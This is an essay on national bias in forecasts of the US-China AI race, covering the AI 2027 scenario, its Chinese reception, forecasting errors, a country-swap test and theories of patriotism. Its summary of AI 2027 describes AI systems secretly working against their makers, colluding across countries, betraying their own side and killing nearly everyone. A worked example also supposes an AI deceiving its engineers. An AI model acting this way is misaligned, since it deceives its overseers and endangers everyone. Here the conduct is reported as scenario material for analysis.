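The American can't treat her colleague's belief that China would stop as proof that the colleague has absorbed propaganda, because whether China would stop is the question they disagree about. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls it debunking when we reject what people tell us by attributing a bias to them, and asks how often it can justify keeping a belief that others dispute. The American would need some reason to think that her colleague's upbringing distorts forecasts more than her own does.

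Often she won't know whether it does. Yarandi (2023) calls these "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. He argues that learning this still gives the believer a reason to try to settle the worry. A forecaster could, for example, ask the colleague which documents led her to 40%.

### OpenBrain and DeepCent

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent AI forecast, shows how hard it is to tell national bias from reasonable judgement. It follows two invented companies month by month. In mid-2026, the Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American one, OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. China's leader then begins to nationalise AI research and has a huge data centre built at a nuclear power plant. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the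 weights of OpenBrain's newest model. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage.

Later that year, a much more advanced OpenBrain AI begins secretly working against its makers, and a whistleblower tells the New York Times. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a false peace between the countries. In 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

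In the other ending, a committee of officials and executives votes 6 to 4 to slow down. The president transfers computing power from other American companies to OpenBrain, whose researchers use the time to build an AI that does what they intend. DeepCent can't slow down without falling further behind, and it has less expertise in alignment. The Chinese Communist Party gives in to wishful thinking and orders a quick fix. The fix fails, and DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China to the American AI.

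The critic SE Gyges objected that in the scenario the Chinese AI always turns out unaligned and "only American AI might be aligned". Gyges thought readers would therefore conclude that making AI safe and making America win are the same task, and that the spy-thriller material about China drowned out the warning about safety. Gyges also thought the scenario resembled an OpenAI business plan, since the government shuts down the leading company's competitors and sells it their computers.

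A commenter on LessWrong replied that what matters is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, and that a Chinese monopolist in the same story would probably build a misaligned one in the same way. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also say that *AI 2027* is a prediction, not a recommendation. America also fares badly in the scenario. Its most advanced AI turns against its makers before the story splits into its two endings, and in one ending nearly all Americans die, along with everyone else. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that power in the happier ending passes to a few dozen technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch, an arrangement he says could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

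These replies show that the scenario is unflattering to America, but they don't explain why the one country that succeeds in aligning its AI is America. Two details in the scenario could explain this regardless of the countries' names. OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, so it can tolerate a delay, as could a Chinese company with the same advantage. The slowdown also follows a leak to a newspaper, which is more likely where the press is free. The party's wishful thinking is harder to justify, because OpenBrain's managers are just as prone to it in the ending where they race on.

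The format adds to the problem because a story has to choose one outcome at each step. Someone who gave American engineers a 55% chance of success and Chinese engineers 45% could write this ending, in which the Americans succeed and the Chinese fail, and readers could not tell how close the author thought the odds were. A third ending, in which DeepCent's engineers find the fault first, would have shown that the authors considered that outcome possible.

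AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives the US and Chinese governments more similar roles. Decisive action by both delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* is explicitly a recommendation, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret.

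### What Chinese readers saw

Chinese-language coverage of the 2027 scenario began within a day of its publication. Researchers collected nine examples, most of them from the first few days, and found that many left out China, DeepCent and the race between the countries.

The article in the most prominent outlets ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news platforms. Its timeline omitted every Chinese element, including the theft of the American model. A video on Bilibili, a site similar to YouTube, showed 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander and stopped before the part about the race with China. A post on Tencent News left out the rivalry but kept the line about China waking up to AI in mid-2026, adding a joke that China had already woken up ahead of schedule.

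Smaller outlets told more of the story. One blogger described the espionage and the Chinese AI's betrayal but called China "East Big". The most faithful retelling was presented as science fiction and had 24 views two weeks later. Another blogger summarised both endings, mentioning DeepCent, and found them as familiar as *The Matrix*.

The researchers suspected that the writers had mostly censored themselves, though they couldn't rule out instructions from editors or officials. The scenario describes a Chinese AI betraying the party, yet its website stayed open to readers in China. The nine reactions also weren't all independent. Several gave the same wrong page count, 76 instead of 71, which suggests that their writers had copied from one another.

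Readers of the edited timeline in Sina Finance learned that AI might escape human control in 2027, but not that a race between two countries would be part of the cause. An American reader could easily remember only the race. Forecasters in Shanghai and Washington could therefore disagree about the scenario partly because they had read different versions of it.

Readers with access to the original responded differently. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, a discussion of the scenario drew more than 155,000 views and at least 36 responses. Several people complained that it made China the villain, and some suspected an attempt to influence American policy. One user took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had been good. National loyalty may explain some of the complaints, since some users also urged Beijing to be tougher on the United States, but Gyges had made much the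 same complaint in English.

### Before and after DeepSeek

English-speaking forecasters have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated Chinese AI. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, exposed many of the underestimates. Later in 2025, a LessWrong user collected examples of underestimates by people worried about AI risk. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for slowing AI development, had said in a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another writer had claimed that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete in building AGI. Gwern had thought that China wasn't investing in a race because it expected to catch up a few years later.

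The LessWrong user argued that these errors were all in the same direction and that hardly anyone had admitted them. The user added that people had supported a pause partly because they thought Western companies were the only serious developers, and that they should now reconsider. Leahy answered that his remark was two years old, that American companies were driving the race when he made it, and that he had since changed his mind. Another participant said that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3. The best available forecast would have been that some unknown Chinese company would eventually do something impressive, and a forecast that vague is hard to score.

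The LessWrong user then went too far, writing that China had caught up and taken the lead. Anthropic estimated that the best American models were still at least several months ahead in May 2026.

Americans had also overestimated China before DeepSeek. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". In November 2024, a member of a commission that advises Congress told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

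*AI 2027* predicted technology more accurately than politics. It forecast a gap of about six months between the US and China in mid-2026, which was close to Anthropic's estimate. But it predicted that Beijing would be sending over 80% of new chips to one giant site by then. In fact, the Chinese government had been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H200.

People from the same countries made errors in both directions, so nationality can't fully explain the errors. Their policy goals may explain more. Those who wanted a pause had reason to hope that China wasn't racing, while those who wanted public money for American AI had reason to fear that it was.

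Part of the argument was about what counts as a race. Lovely suggested looking for a dramatic step, such as the government gathering much of the country's computing power into projects that it owned or paid for. His opponent thought that publishing models close to the best in the world was enough proof. A third participant pointed out that a company can want excellent language models without believing in AGI.

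Applying each definition to both countries removes some of the confusion. By Lovely's standard, neither China nor the United States was racing in 2025, and he said so. Some American companies were racing, with varying government support. By his opponent's standard, both countries were racing. A forecaster who claims that only one of them was racing needs a single definition under which that is true.

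### Thirty years or seventy-four

Regional differences also appear in forecasts unrelated to the race. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of this happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had done so in North America.

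The question named no country and gave neither group an obvious reason for national pride. Many of the researchers from Asia had moved elsewhere, so the gap reflects where people started out more than where they worked. Nobody has established what caused the gap. The situation is close to Cohen's case, because an American researcher in 2016 had no independent reason to think an American degree gave better insight into the date. Under Vavova's rule, both groups should have become less confident.

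These figures predate ChatGPT and the systems that followed. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier and almost exactly the date the Asian group had given in 2016. That date hasn't arrived yet, but the North American group's forecast of about 2090 now looks much less plausible.

Surveys of the public also show a gap between regions, though they measure people's hopes for AI more than their predictions of when it will advance. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. A forecaster surrounded by enthusiasm might expect companies and governments to adopt AI faster than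 one surrounded by suspicion would, and each could be right about their own country.

### Swapping the countries in a forecast

Laboratory experiments can detect national bias in groups, but a forecaster needs another way to check a single forecast. The test below applies the country swap to the forecast's probabilities.

1. Write the forecast as a chain of steps, and give the probability of each step if the steps before it have happened.
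2. Exchange the countries' roles, so that the leader becomes the follower, and estimate every probability again.
3. List the probabilities that changed.
4. For each change, give a reason that names no country, and check that the facts support it.
5. Where there is no such reason, use the same probability for both countries and calculate the result again.

Suppose engineers in the leading country have just found signs that a dangerous AI is deceiving them, and a forecaster wants to know whether the country would repair it in time. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

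| Step | US leads | China leads, first estimate | Reason given for the difference | China leads, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News of the fault gets out of the company | 80% | 50% | A free press can publish leaks | 50% |
| The government then orders a slowdown | 50% | 20% | "The CCP would never slow down" | 50% |
| Engineers repair the AI before the rival catches up | 60% | 40% | Less computing power and fewer alignment researchers | 50% |
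| All three | 24% | 4% | | 12.5% |

The reason about the press names no country, and China's press is in fact less free, so the difference stays. (Someone could answer that party officials inside Chinese companies would pass on the news without any newspaper. That reason names no country either, and it would narrow the gap.)

The reason given for the second step only restates the forecast and adds the party's name. The forecaster might instead give a reason that applies to one-party governments in general, but would then have to consider that such governments also fear losing power to an AI. If the forecaster finds no better reason, both countries get the same figure.

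The reason for the third step is half right. China has less computing power today, but in the swapped forecast it is the leader, with the advantage that comes from leading. The shortage of experienced alignment researchers might remain, so the forecaster raises the estimate from 40% to 50% rather than to 60%.

The American project first seemed six times as likely to succeed as the Chinese one. After the revision, it is about twice as likely. The forecaster may not know whether 50% or 20% is the better figure for a government slowdown, but the ratio is the same with either, provided both countries get the same figure. At 20%, the totals fall to 9.6% for the American project and 5% for the Chinese one.

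People are good at inventing reasons for what they already believe, so it helps to write down the reason for each changed probability before calculating the totals. A colleague could then judge the reasons with the countries' names removed. Probabilities that didn't change also deserve checking. If a forecaster gives both governments the same chance of hiding an accident, though only one faces independent courts and newspapers, the equal figures may be as poorly justified as unequal ones.

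### Who "we" are

Forecasts about the race often use "we" without saying who is included. The word can mean the forecasters, their country or all of humanity within a few pages. In a 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance, who had read the 2027 scenario, wondered whether a pause would be possible. He worried that China might not join one, and that "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The "we" that might pause is the United States, but the "we" that might be enslaved could be Americans or everyone.

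The word "we" can also appear in a text that recommends cooperation. *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's post about the 2040 scenario, describes analysts who insist that China will continue its research "if we unilaterally slow or regulate AI". The analysts are American, so the word is natural, but for a reader in Nairobi it turns a forecast about two foreign governments into advice from one of them. Writing "if the United States slows down, China will continue" takes a few more words and makes it easy to swap the countries. "If the leader slows down, the follower will continue" is a broader claim, because it is about followers in general.

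Forecasters should arguably also state their nationality when a forecast depends on judgement and nobody will be able to check it for years. A reader who learns that a scenario's five authors all come from one country has a reason to look harder at how it treats the rival country. The short biographies in *AI 2027* omit nationality but give the authors' former jobs and forecasting records, which are probably better guides to their accuracy.

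Nationality is a crude measure. It doesn't distinguish a Chinese citizen who has worked in California for 20 years from one who advises a ministry in Beijing. It also gives readers an easy way to dismiss a forecast without reading it, which would hurt some people more than others. A Chinese-born researcher at an American company might face questions about loyalty that a Canadian colleague would not, and might stop publishing forecasts.

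More specific information would be fairer and more useful. Forecasters could say which languages they read, which governments or companies pay them, and whether publishing an unwelcome answer could get them into trouble. If nobody on a team reads Chinese, disclosing that would tell readers a good deal about its forecasts of Beijing. Better still, the team could ask someone who reads Chinese to estimate the same probabilities separately, and publish both sets.

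## Loyalty to one's own country and the view from elsewhere

An American forecaster who has run all the reversal tests may still say she wants her own country to win, just as she wants her own children to do well. Saying so is more honest than inventing a reason about Chinese engineers. Swapping the countries can't expose a hidden preference, because she has stated hers openly. But a problem arises when she asks other people to act on that preference.

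### Reasons for anyone and reasons for members

If a Chinese victory would put more people under lasting surveillance, a Kenyan has as much reason as an American to want to prevent it. By contrast, a mother has a reason to pay for her son's schooling that her neighbours don't share, though they may have similar reasons concerning other children. Philosophers call the mother's reason agent-relative because it depends on her relation to her son. A reason that depends on membership of a group, such as a nation, is group-relative and holds only for members.

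MacIntyre (1984), in *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, illustrates the difference with two scholars in the First World War. Max Weber claimed that Germany deserved support because it was defending *Kultur*, and Émile Durkheim claimed that France deserved support because it was defending civilisation. MacIntyre doesn't count either argument as patriotism. Only the French can be patriotic about France, but both men appealed to an ideal, so their reasons, if good, would apply equally to a Swede.

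By this definition, the government premise isn't patriotic, since it is based on courts and elections that anyone might value. A patriot would still want America to win if the two countries swapped governments.

### The case for loyalty

MacIntyre bases the case for patriotism on how people become moral. They learn right and wrong from a particular community. The rules they learn protect goods they enjoy in that community's life, and they need the people around them to hold them to those rules. Someone cut off from the community would probably lose all moral standards, so loyalty to it comes before the rest of morality. MacIntyre also argues that a country needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first judging each war from a neutral standpoint.

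He presents this as the patriot's best case and doesn't claim to have proved it. He concedes that patriotism may require someone to support a project that is vital to the nation but bad for humanity, and so calls patriotism "a permanent source of moral danger". He thinks impartial morality is dangerous too, because it lets people reason their way out of the ties that hold a society together.

MacIntyre's patriot is loyal to the nation as a continuing project, but not unconditionally loyal to its government. His example is Adam von Trott, a German patriot whom the Nazis executed after the failed 1944 attempt on Hitler's life. An American patriot of this kind might oppose the race because they think a president with a superintelligence would be the greatest threat to the American project.

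Stephen Nathanson, an American philosopher, defends a milder loyalty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) explains, he objects that people may learn their morality from a family, a town or a church, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't show that they owe their first loyalty to a nation. Nathanson's "moderate patriotism" allows special concern for one's own country within limits that apply to everyone. A moderate patriot fights only in just wars and withdraws support from a country that falls below certain standards. Concern for human beings in general sometimes overrides concern for compatriots. Marcia Baron similarly thinks it can be good for an American to put American interests first "with respect to certain matters and within limits", and equally good for a Cuban to put Cuban interests first.

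Simon Keller argues that patriots want to believe their country deserves their loyalty, so they judge its record more generously than another country's and hide this from themselves. If he is right, a patriot is a poor judge of whether American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones. But a patriot can avoid the problem if her only reason for loyalty is "this is my home", which requires no flattering beliefs about the country. A forecaster who wants America to win because it is her country can still admit that Chinese laboratories might be just as careful.

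### Fumes across a border

Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) questions the assumption that special treatment for compatriots always means better treatment. Using established law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, Goodin finds several ways a state must treat foreigners more carefully than its own citizens. A state may dam a river wholly inside its territory to the disadvantage of citizens downstream, but it may not do this to foreigners when the river crosses a border. It may let factory fumes harm its own citizens but not people abroad. American law at the time limited the liability of nuclear plant operators to $560 million, but if a reactor in Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised that limit for Canadian victims.

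Goodin agrees that in other ways states owe more to their citizens than to foreigners. They must protect citizens from attack, even abroad, and provide them with basic necessities. His examples suggest that priority for compatriots is strongest when a government is giving help and weakest when it is causing harm. An AI that escaped control would be like the fumes, though far worse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodin himself explains national duties as a division of labour. People can usually do more for those close to them, so everyone benefits if each group looks after its own members first. On this account, duties to compatriots derive from duties to people in general, and Goodin accepts that "'our fellow countrymen' are not so very special after all". Patriots find this account alien, much as a mother would if told she should love her son because it was efficient.

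Andrew Mason replies that citizens owe one another priority because citizenship is valuable in itself. Citizens, he argues, are equals who together control much of their own lives. The encyclopedia entry doubts that this is enough. If a person can save only one of two strangers, it isn't obvious that she should choose one because he is a compatriot.

On Goodin's account, Washington has a special responsibility to protect Americans from a Chinese superintelligence. But it has that responsibility because people generally benefit when each government protects its own citizens, so the responsibility couldn't justify a race that made people generally worse off.

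### What loyalty costs the race argument

McMahan's *The Limits of National Partiality* distinguishes nationalists who allow every nation to favour its own members from those who claim this right for their nation alone. McMahan considers the second view not worth discussing. An American who holds the first view must accept that an engineer in Shenzhen who works nights to overtake OpenAI has as good a reason for his work as an engineer in San Francisco has. She can't say the Shenzhen engineer is wrong to try, though she can still want to beat him.

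Loyalty to America also gives people who belong to neither country no reason to help the US win the race, though the US needs their help. Export controls depend on firms such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. A Dutch minister who gives up sales to China needs a reason that a Dutch voter could accept. The minister might cite the government premise or a trade deal with Washington, but couldn't appeal to American patriotism.

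An American AI project may also endanger foreigners. Suppose it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. With about 350 million people in the United States and about 8 billion elsewhere, the expected loss is 3.5 million Americans and 80 million foreigners. Even if a loyal American counts one American life as equal to ten foreign ones, foreigners account for about 70% of the weighted loss. She can't determine from loyalty alone whether ten is the right number, or whether she may expose people to this risk without asking them. McMahan calls it implausibly extreme to hold that nothing limits what a nation may do to outsiders for its own benefit. Moderate patriots agree, but neither he nor they give a figure.

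She may answer that the American project also protects foreigners by saving them from Chinese domination. That may be true, but this reason appeals to everyone's interests, not only Americans', so to rely on it she has to show that the protection is worth the risk to those foreigners.

### When everyone is loyal

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two parents, each of whom can either save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If both save their own child, both children suffer the greater harm. If both save the other's child, both children suffer only the lesser one. Parfit calls a principle like putting one's own child first "directly collectively self-defeating" because, if everyone follows it successfully, everyone achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it.

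Two loyal governments can be in the same position. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, both race and each gets 4 instead of 6. A government that cared equally about the people of both countries would hold back even if its rival raced, because the two payoffs would total 9 rather than 8. But its own people would get 0, the outcome a loyalist fears.

The loyalist can reply that Parfit has found a coordination problem but hasn't shown that loyalty is a mistake. A loyal American has every reason to sign an agreement that gives Americans 6 instead of 4, and to pay for the inspections needed to make it work. Parfit himself suggested revising ordinary morality in roughly this way, so that people should do what is better for everyone's children when they believe enough others will do the same. But he thought the problem was more serious for a morality than for a theory of self-interest, because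 everyone is meant to follow a morality together.

His revision doesn't require anyone to hold back alone, so the loyalist's answer depends on whether China would keep an agreement. The charge that mutual loyalty defeats itself also applies only if both countries lose by racing. If America were certain to win safely, mutual loyalty would be bad for the Chinese but not for Americans.

### Choosing without a nationality

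The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Harsanyi, writing in the 1950s, gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that a rational chooser would pick whatever made people best off on average. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), did not let the chooser know the odds and thought that a sensible one would protect the worst-off position. He designed this "veil of ignorance" for the institutions of a single society. When he later turned to international relations, he put representatives of whole peoples behind it. Other philosophers, including Charles Beitz, wanted to put every individual in the world behind it.

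If people who didn't know their nationality had an equal chance of being anyone in the world, as Harsanyi assumed, they would have about a 4% chance of being American, a 17% chance of being Chinese and a 79% chance of being neither. The person who asked on LessWrong in April 2025 why anyone should prefer an American AI was neither American nor Chinese.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, an American victory gives Americans lives worth 0.9 and a Chinese victory gives the Chinese lives worth 0.7. The table varies how each winner treats outsiders, including the people of the losing country. These values are invented.

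| Outsiders under a US victory | Outsiders under a Chinese victory | Average, US victory | Average, Chinese victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Better government in America hardly affects these averages, because so few people live there. If both winners treat outsiders equally well, a Chinese victory scores slightly higher, but only because more people are on the winning side. That advantage disappears if the CCP gives its own citizens lives worth less than about 0.59. A difference of 0.1 in the treatment of outsiders matters much more, and favours whichever country treats them better. Under Rawls's rule, the results are the same in the second and third rows but tied in the first, because outsiders are the worst-off group in every case.

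The government premise would have only limited influence on this chooser, because how a government behaves at home may be a poor guide to how it behaves abroad. The chooser might also ask for an option missing from the table, in which neither country dominates and everyone has a life worth 0.65. The average would then be higher than under any of these victories.

MacIntyre's patriot would refuse to reason from behind the veil because, on that view, a person stripped of nationality is a "citizen of nowhere" whose choices have no authority over real people. A less drastic reply is that people behind the veil might well allow everyone some loyalty to their own country, because they would expect to have a country and to value it. They would be much less likely to allow a loyalty that put everyone else in danger.

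### Experiments with the veil

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested whether this reasoning changes people's decisions. In seven experiments with 6,261 participants, some people first said what they would want in a dilemma if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then faced the ordinary version. They chose the option that did the most good overall more often than participants who had faced only the ordinary version. Further experiments suggested that neither practice with probabilities nor simply taking other people's perspectives explained the effect.

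In the experiment closest to national loyalty, participants chose whether a real donation went to a charity in the United States or a more effective one in India. Those who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the Indian charity. But nobody's safety depended on the choice, and India was not a rival of the United States.

In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang and colleagues used the method again to ask whether younger patients should have priority for scarce ventilators. Older participants tended to oppose this, but their opposition reversed when they first considered what they would want if they did not know their age. The researchers found the effect in a study of 414 people and in a replication with 1,276. This is useful evidence about the race argument because the exercise changed older participants' answers even though they had a personal stake in the question.

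People's choices behind the veil may depend on the problem. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), had people choose a principle for an AI assistant in a group game where some players started at a disadvantage. Those who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose an assistant that helped the worst-off player, which is closer to Rawls than to Harsanyi. None of these experiments tested views on who should win a contest between countries.

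### What people in other countries say

*China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports Gallup's 2025 surveys of more than 130 countries. In the median country, 36% approved of China's leadership and 31% approved of America's. Median approval of Germany's leadership was higher, at 48%. In 45% of countries, more people disapproved than approved of China's leadership, and the same was true of America's.

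*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer Pew survey, which covered 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. China had the better image in 25 countries and the United States in six, while the other five were about evenly divided.

| Country | Favourable view of the US | Favourable view of China |
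|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 63% | 76% |
| Brazil | 47% | 46% |
| Canada | 33% | 44% |
| Mexico | 40% | 59% |
| Netherlands | 25% | 34% |
| India | 45% | 23% |
| Japan | 50% | 11% |

People in Canada and Mexico, America's neighbours, prefer China, while people in India, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, all near China, prefer America. But familiarity does not always breed dislike, since Pakistan borders China and has the most favourable view of it, at 90%.

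How people compare the US and Chinese governments depends on whether they are asked about conduct at home or abroad. In the median country, 39% said the US government respects its people's personal freedoms, and 26% said the same of China's. But in 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45% for China. In South Africa, 64% thought China took the interests of countries like theirs into account, and 42% thought the United States did.

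Few surveys have asked about AI itself. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, come closest to asking who should lead. They asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The interviews took place in early 2025, before China overtook the United States in Pew's general ratings.

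The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones, and were sharply split on Chinese models. The article says a "clear majority" in 11 countries thought China was ahead in AI, but this is an overstatement for at least two of America's neighbours and allies. According to figures quoted by Futurism, only 40% of Canadians and 49% of Mexicans thought China was ahead, although fewer in each country named the United States.

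Many people would rather not side with either the United States or China. In a poll of nine EU countries, described in The Star's *Most Europeans want to keep same distance between US and China* (2025), 55% wanted to stay equally distant from both, about a fifth preferred to side with the United States, and 4% preferred China. Even among Americans, only 43% think it extremely or very important that their country leads the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*.

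### Why popularity is weak evidence

These ratings change much faster than the things that would decide how a country used superintelligence. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36% in three years, while China's rose from 32% to 46%. Ray and colleagues show that approval of the United States changes with the president, from 49% in Barack Obama's first year to 30% in Donald Trump's. Choosing the winner by popularity would have favoured the United States in 2023 and China in 2026.

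Most respondents were also judging trade, wars and leaders rather than AI. Only 12% of Kenyans told Poushter and colleagues that they had heard or read a lot about AI. Even the answers about regulating AI tended to follow how much people liked each power in general. A median across countries also gives each country equal weight, so India, which has over 1.4 billion inhabitants and prefers the United States, counts no more than Singapore.

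The answers about interference are more useful, because they concern how each power treats outsiders, which is what mattered most behind the veil. But the United States has had far more opportunity to interfere, having been the strongest military power for decades, with bases and alliances all over the world. Foreigners who have lived with American power know its faults from experience, but they mostly have to guess how China would behave in the same position.
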